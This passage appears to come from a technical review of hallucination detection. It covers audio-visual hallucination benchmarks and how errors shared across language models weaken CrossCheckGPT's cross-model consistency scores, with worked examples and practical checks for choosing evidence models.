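When a model describes a video freely, it is hard to tell whether the picture misled it about the sound or the other way round. Later benchmarks instead ask fixed questions with known answers. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models report seeing things that are only in the audio, or hearing things that are only in the picture. It has 2,136 videos, almost half of which combine the picture of one clip with the sound of another. One type of question asks whether a visible object is making a sound, and the right answer is yes for exactly half of these questions.

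Kim, Oh and colleagues report that Google's Gemini-Flash answered yes to 81.7% of these questions. It also answered yes 79.1% of the time when it received only the sound, so the picture seems to explain little of this tendency. The picture interfered more clearly with Video-LLaMA2, which was right 79.8% of the time with sound alone and 74.2% with the picture added.

*AVHBench* contains few questions about what people say. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with 2,405 pairs of cooking videos and questions. In one task, the model has to decide whether the speech, which comes from either the same video or another one, describes what is on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93.1% of the time. The open model Qwen3-Omni was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could transcribe most of the speech correctly. When asked whether the event described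 came before, during or after the speech, even Gemini was right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Researchers still use *AVHBench* to test remedies for these errors, for example in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026). In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) swapped pictures and sounds between clips to measure how much each influenced the models' answers. In both model families they examined, the picture influenced answers to questions about sound roughly as much as the sound did, so a model that sees a cello while a trumpet plays may report a cello.

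A benchmark with prepared answers would catch that mistake no matter how many models made it. CrossCheckGPT might miss it, because three of the six models that supplied its evidence about sound also had access to the picture and might all wrongly report the sound of a cello.

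## Shared errors and the choice of evidence models

CrossCheckGPT can catch an invented detail only if most of the evidence models don't invent it too. To test how much the choice of evidence models matters, Sun and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with one model family at a time. Four of their eight evidence models derive from Llama-2-7B and the other four from Mistral-7B. Vicuna, one of the targets, belongs to the Llama-2 family. Lower scores are better.

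| Evidence models | Vicuna's score | Mistral's score | Correlation with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama-2 models | 42.9% | 45.7% | 55.5% |
| Four Mistral models | 45.0% | 41.8% | 81.7% |
| All eight | 44.8% | 44.9% | 82.3% |

Each model scored better than the other when the evidence came from models related to it. Part of this advantage arose because Vicuna was compared with its own output, which made up a quarter of the Llama-2 passages. The two models nearly tied when all eight evidence models were used.

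Sun and colleagues address this by using a wide range of evidence models, and the near-tie supports them. But the full set matched the benchmark ranking barely better than the Mistral models alone. Mixing probably helps mainly by protecting users from relying on the wrong family, since nobody without a reference ranking could have known that the Llama-2 evidence was so much worse. The mix also contains only two families, and Falcon-7B is the one target that belongs to neither. The experiment doesn't show how much this disadvantaged it.

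The weighting formula does not correct for shared errors, because it depends only on each evidence model's self-consistency. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores similarity between models and leave that to future research. If an evidence set contains one model, three retrained versions of it and one unrelated model, all equally self-consistent, the four related models get 80% of the weight.

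This problem may explain why the NeurIPS abstract of *CrossCheckGPT* makes only the weaker claim that the distribution of hallucinations differs between systems. But systems with different distributions can still share errors. Suppose one evidence model gives a wrong birth year in 90% of its passages and another gives the same wrong year in 60%. A target's sentence with that year would score only 0.25.

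### How often models make the same errors

Models can agree even about things that do not exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had one model invent a concept, for instance in physics, and write a question about it with four options, one marked as correct. A second model then answered without seeing the mark. Across 13 models from four families, the second model picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the first model wrote a passage about the concept and based the question on it, the figure rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the passage. The marked option in these questions was often the longest, which gave some answers away, but always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86%.

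Models also share errors on real questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. An evidence set made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than it looks. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

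Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

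In CrossCheck-implicit, the evidence models judge a sentence directly, and their agreement can also mislead. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in each of a set of true claims and asked three small models from different companies whether the altered claims were factual. All three accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of the claims with a wrong name, which is 18 times the expected rate. These figures cover only claims that GPT-4o recognized as false, so the errors were detectable. Larger models did not solve the problem, since three of them unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small ones.

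Kohli estimated how many independent opinions a panel of nine models from seven families really contains. The formula is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The judges' task was to decide whether one short text follows from another, which resembles the question that the judge answers in CrossCheck-explicit. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

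Reweighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. CrossCheckGPT has no correct answers to set its weights with, so reweighting is unlikely to work better there. But the methods Kohli tried did not model the similarity between judges, and a weighting that did might still help.

### How far this applies to open-ended text

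None of these experiments compared passages that models wrote freely. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, Kim, Garg and colleagues, and Manrique and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, while Zhou and Lin and Kohli used short claims or pairs of short texts. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong will often choose the same wrong answer because there are only three, whereas a biography can be wrong in many more ways.

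Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems with numerical answers, and it happened on 0.4% of a larger mathematics set. The rate was 3.0% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. The number of options can't fully explain these rates, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and GPQA has only four. Common misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key may matter more.

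The best evidence from free-text answers is more reassuring. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that when a model consistently made an error on a factual question, other models seldom made the same one. Free text probably reduces the overlap in errors, but does not remove it.

The overlap probably also depends on the version of CrossCheckGPT. In the explicit version, an evidence model has to generate the same made-up claim independently. In the implicit version, it is given the claim and only has to rate it as plausible, which is much closer to choosing an option or accepting a claim. The results above therefore give more reason for caution about the implicit version.

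CrossCheckGPT is probably better at catching specific fabrications than vague or stereotypical ones. Two models with no information about a chemist will rarely make up the same date of birth, but both may well write that she won several awards.

### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

When the evidence models share a target's errors, that target's score is too low. The ranking can also be wrong if the evidence models share more errors with some targets than with others. In this invented example, the evidence supports every true sentence, so only false sentences add to the score.

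| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 15% |
| Share of errors that the evidence catches | 50% | 90% |
| Score | 10% | 13.5% |

Model A makes more errors than model B but gets the better score. If the evidence exposed half of each model's errors, the scores would be 10% for A and 7.5% for B, which are too low but in the right order. With true error rates of 20% and 15%, A scores better than B whenever the share of A's errors that the evidence exposes is less than three quarters (15/20) of the share for B.

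In practice CrossCheckGPT also counts some true sentences as unsupported. If e is the true error rate, c the share of false sentences that the evidence fails to support and f the share of true sentences that it fails to support, the score is

s = ec + (1 − e)f = f + e(c − f)

If c is 50% and f is 30% for both models, A scores 34% and B scores 33%. The order is still right, but the real difference of five percentage points has shrunk to one, so a small amount of noise could reverse the order. Equal sharing therefore preserves the order only if the evidence rejects false sentences more often than true ones, and noise is more likely to change the ranking when those two rates are close.

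Unequal sharing of errors is a realistic risk. In the test with single families, changing the evidence reversed the order of Vicuna and Mistral. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar bias when they graded models using another model's answers instead of the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

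### What other models still add

Shared errors reduce the value of evidence from other models, but they don't eliminate it. To estimate the best result any self-check could achieve, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from how well a model's answers agreed with each other. Existing methods were already close to that limit. Adding a second model's answers raised the limit, even in some cases where the second model was weaker. A weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. These experiments used short questions and answers.

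Longer responses also benefit slightly. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) introduced FINCH-ZK, which rewords the prompt, collects replies from several models and compares each sentence of the response being checked with those replies. A judge labels the sentence accurate, contradicted or neutral, and a neutral label counts as half an error. This reduces the penalty that CrossCheck-explicit gives to true details missing from the evidence.

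On 847 responses with human labels, FINCH-ZK had an F1 score of 65.1, against 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that contain errors, with recall, the share of faulty responses that are flagged. When Goel and colleagues took all the replies from one model but kept the reworded prompts, F1 fell to 62.0, so using other models added about three points. Most of the gain was in precision, which was 83.8% with several models and 77.2% with one. Recall was only slightly higher, at 53.2% against 51.8%, so both versions missed nearly half of the faulty responses.

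Liu also found that the benefit depends on the subject. Each method chose among twelve answers that one model had written to each problem. On 30 competition mathematics problems, choosing by agreement among a panel of several models gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the twelve answers. On GPQA, where the panel shared more errors, the advantage was only 2.6 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

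### Finding errors in single responses

CrossCheckGPT can also look for errors in a single response. When Sun and colleagues tested this on biographies written by GPT-3, Mistral-7B was the best single evidence model and clearly beat a method based on word probabilities. But that method used LLaMA-30B's word probabilities in place of GPT-3's. According to *SelfCheckGPT*, GPT-3's own probabilities agree much better with the human labels for whole passages than LLaMA-30B's do, and the best version of SelfCheckGPT agrees better still.

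The first three columns below show how well each method finds one type of sentence, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the average precision going down a list of sentences ranked from most to least likely to be of that type. Major errors are sentences that annotators judged wholly invented, in passages that were not entirely invented.

| Method | False sentences | Major errors | True sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
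|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| LLaMA-30B's probabilities | 80.9 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| CrossCheckGPT with Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| Best version of SelfCheckGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

SelfCheckGPT was clearly better on everything except major errors. The comparison is not quite fair to CrossCheckGPT, because its evidence came from a single small model that probably contained less information about these people than GPT-3. SelfCheckGPT also used ChatGPT as its judge. CrossCheckGPT might have done better with a full set of evidence models, but Sun and colleagues don't report testing this. Their results do not show that cross-checking is the better way to find errors in a single response.

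The advantage on major errors may exist because GPT-3 repeated some of its false claims from one reply to the next, while there was no particular reason to expect the same claims from Mistral-7B.

### Checks on the evidence models

Users of CrossCheckGPT should choose evidence models from several families, counting all versions of one base model as a single family. Giving each family the same total weight is also sensible. In the earlier example of four related models and one unrelated model, the related models would then have half of the total weight instead of 80%.

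Companies do not always disclose what a model derives from, but its writing may indicate it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's texts compressed together than separately. Texts that share many patterns compress well together. The researchers then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the least similar. Measuring text similarity requires no labels, so it could help a user choose between candidates. But the link is weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

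The next check is to leave out each family in turn and rank the targets again. This takes almost no extra work with the explicit version, because the user already has a verdict on every passage and only needs to recalculate the averages. If two targets swap places when one family drops out, as Vicuna and Mistral did, it is safer to treat them as tied. A stable ranking is a good sign, but it can't rule out errors that every family shares.

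Finding those errors requires some correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using true labels to measure the bias for each combination of grader and model. For CrossCheckGPT, a user could pick sentences at random from each target's responses, check them against reliable sources, and calculate how often the evidence rejects false sentences and how often it rejects true ones. The sample should include sentences that all the evidence supports, because shared errors would be among them.

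About twenty false sentences per target would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 90%. With the error rates in the example above, the user would have to check about 100 sentences from model A and 133 from model B to find that many. A sample of this size is enough to reveal a large bias but not to correct the scores precisely. Dividing A's score of 10% by its catch rate of 50% gives the true error rate of 20%, but with only twenty false sentences the estimate could easily be between 16% and 26%.

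The sample also has to resemble the prompts in the ranking. Zhou and Lin found that a majority of their small models wrongly accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims, but 43% of claims with a wrong number. A user who switches to a new kind of prompt or replaces an evidence model should therefore label a new sample.
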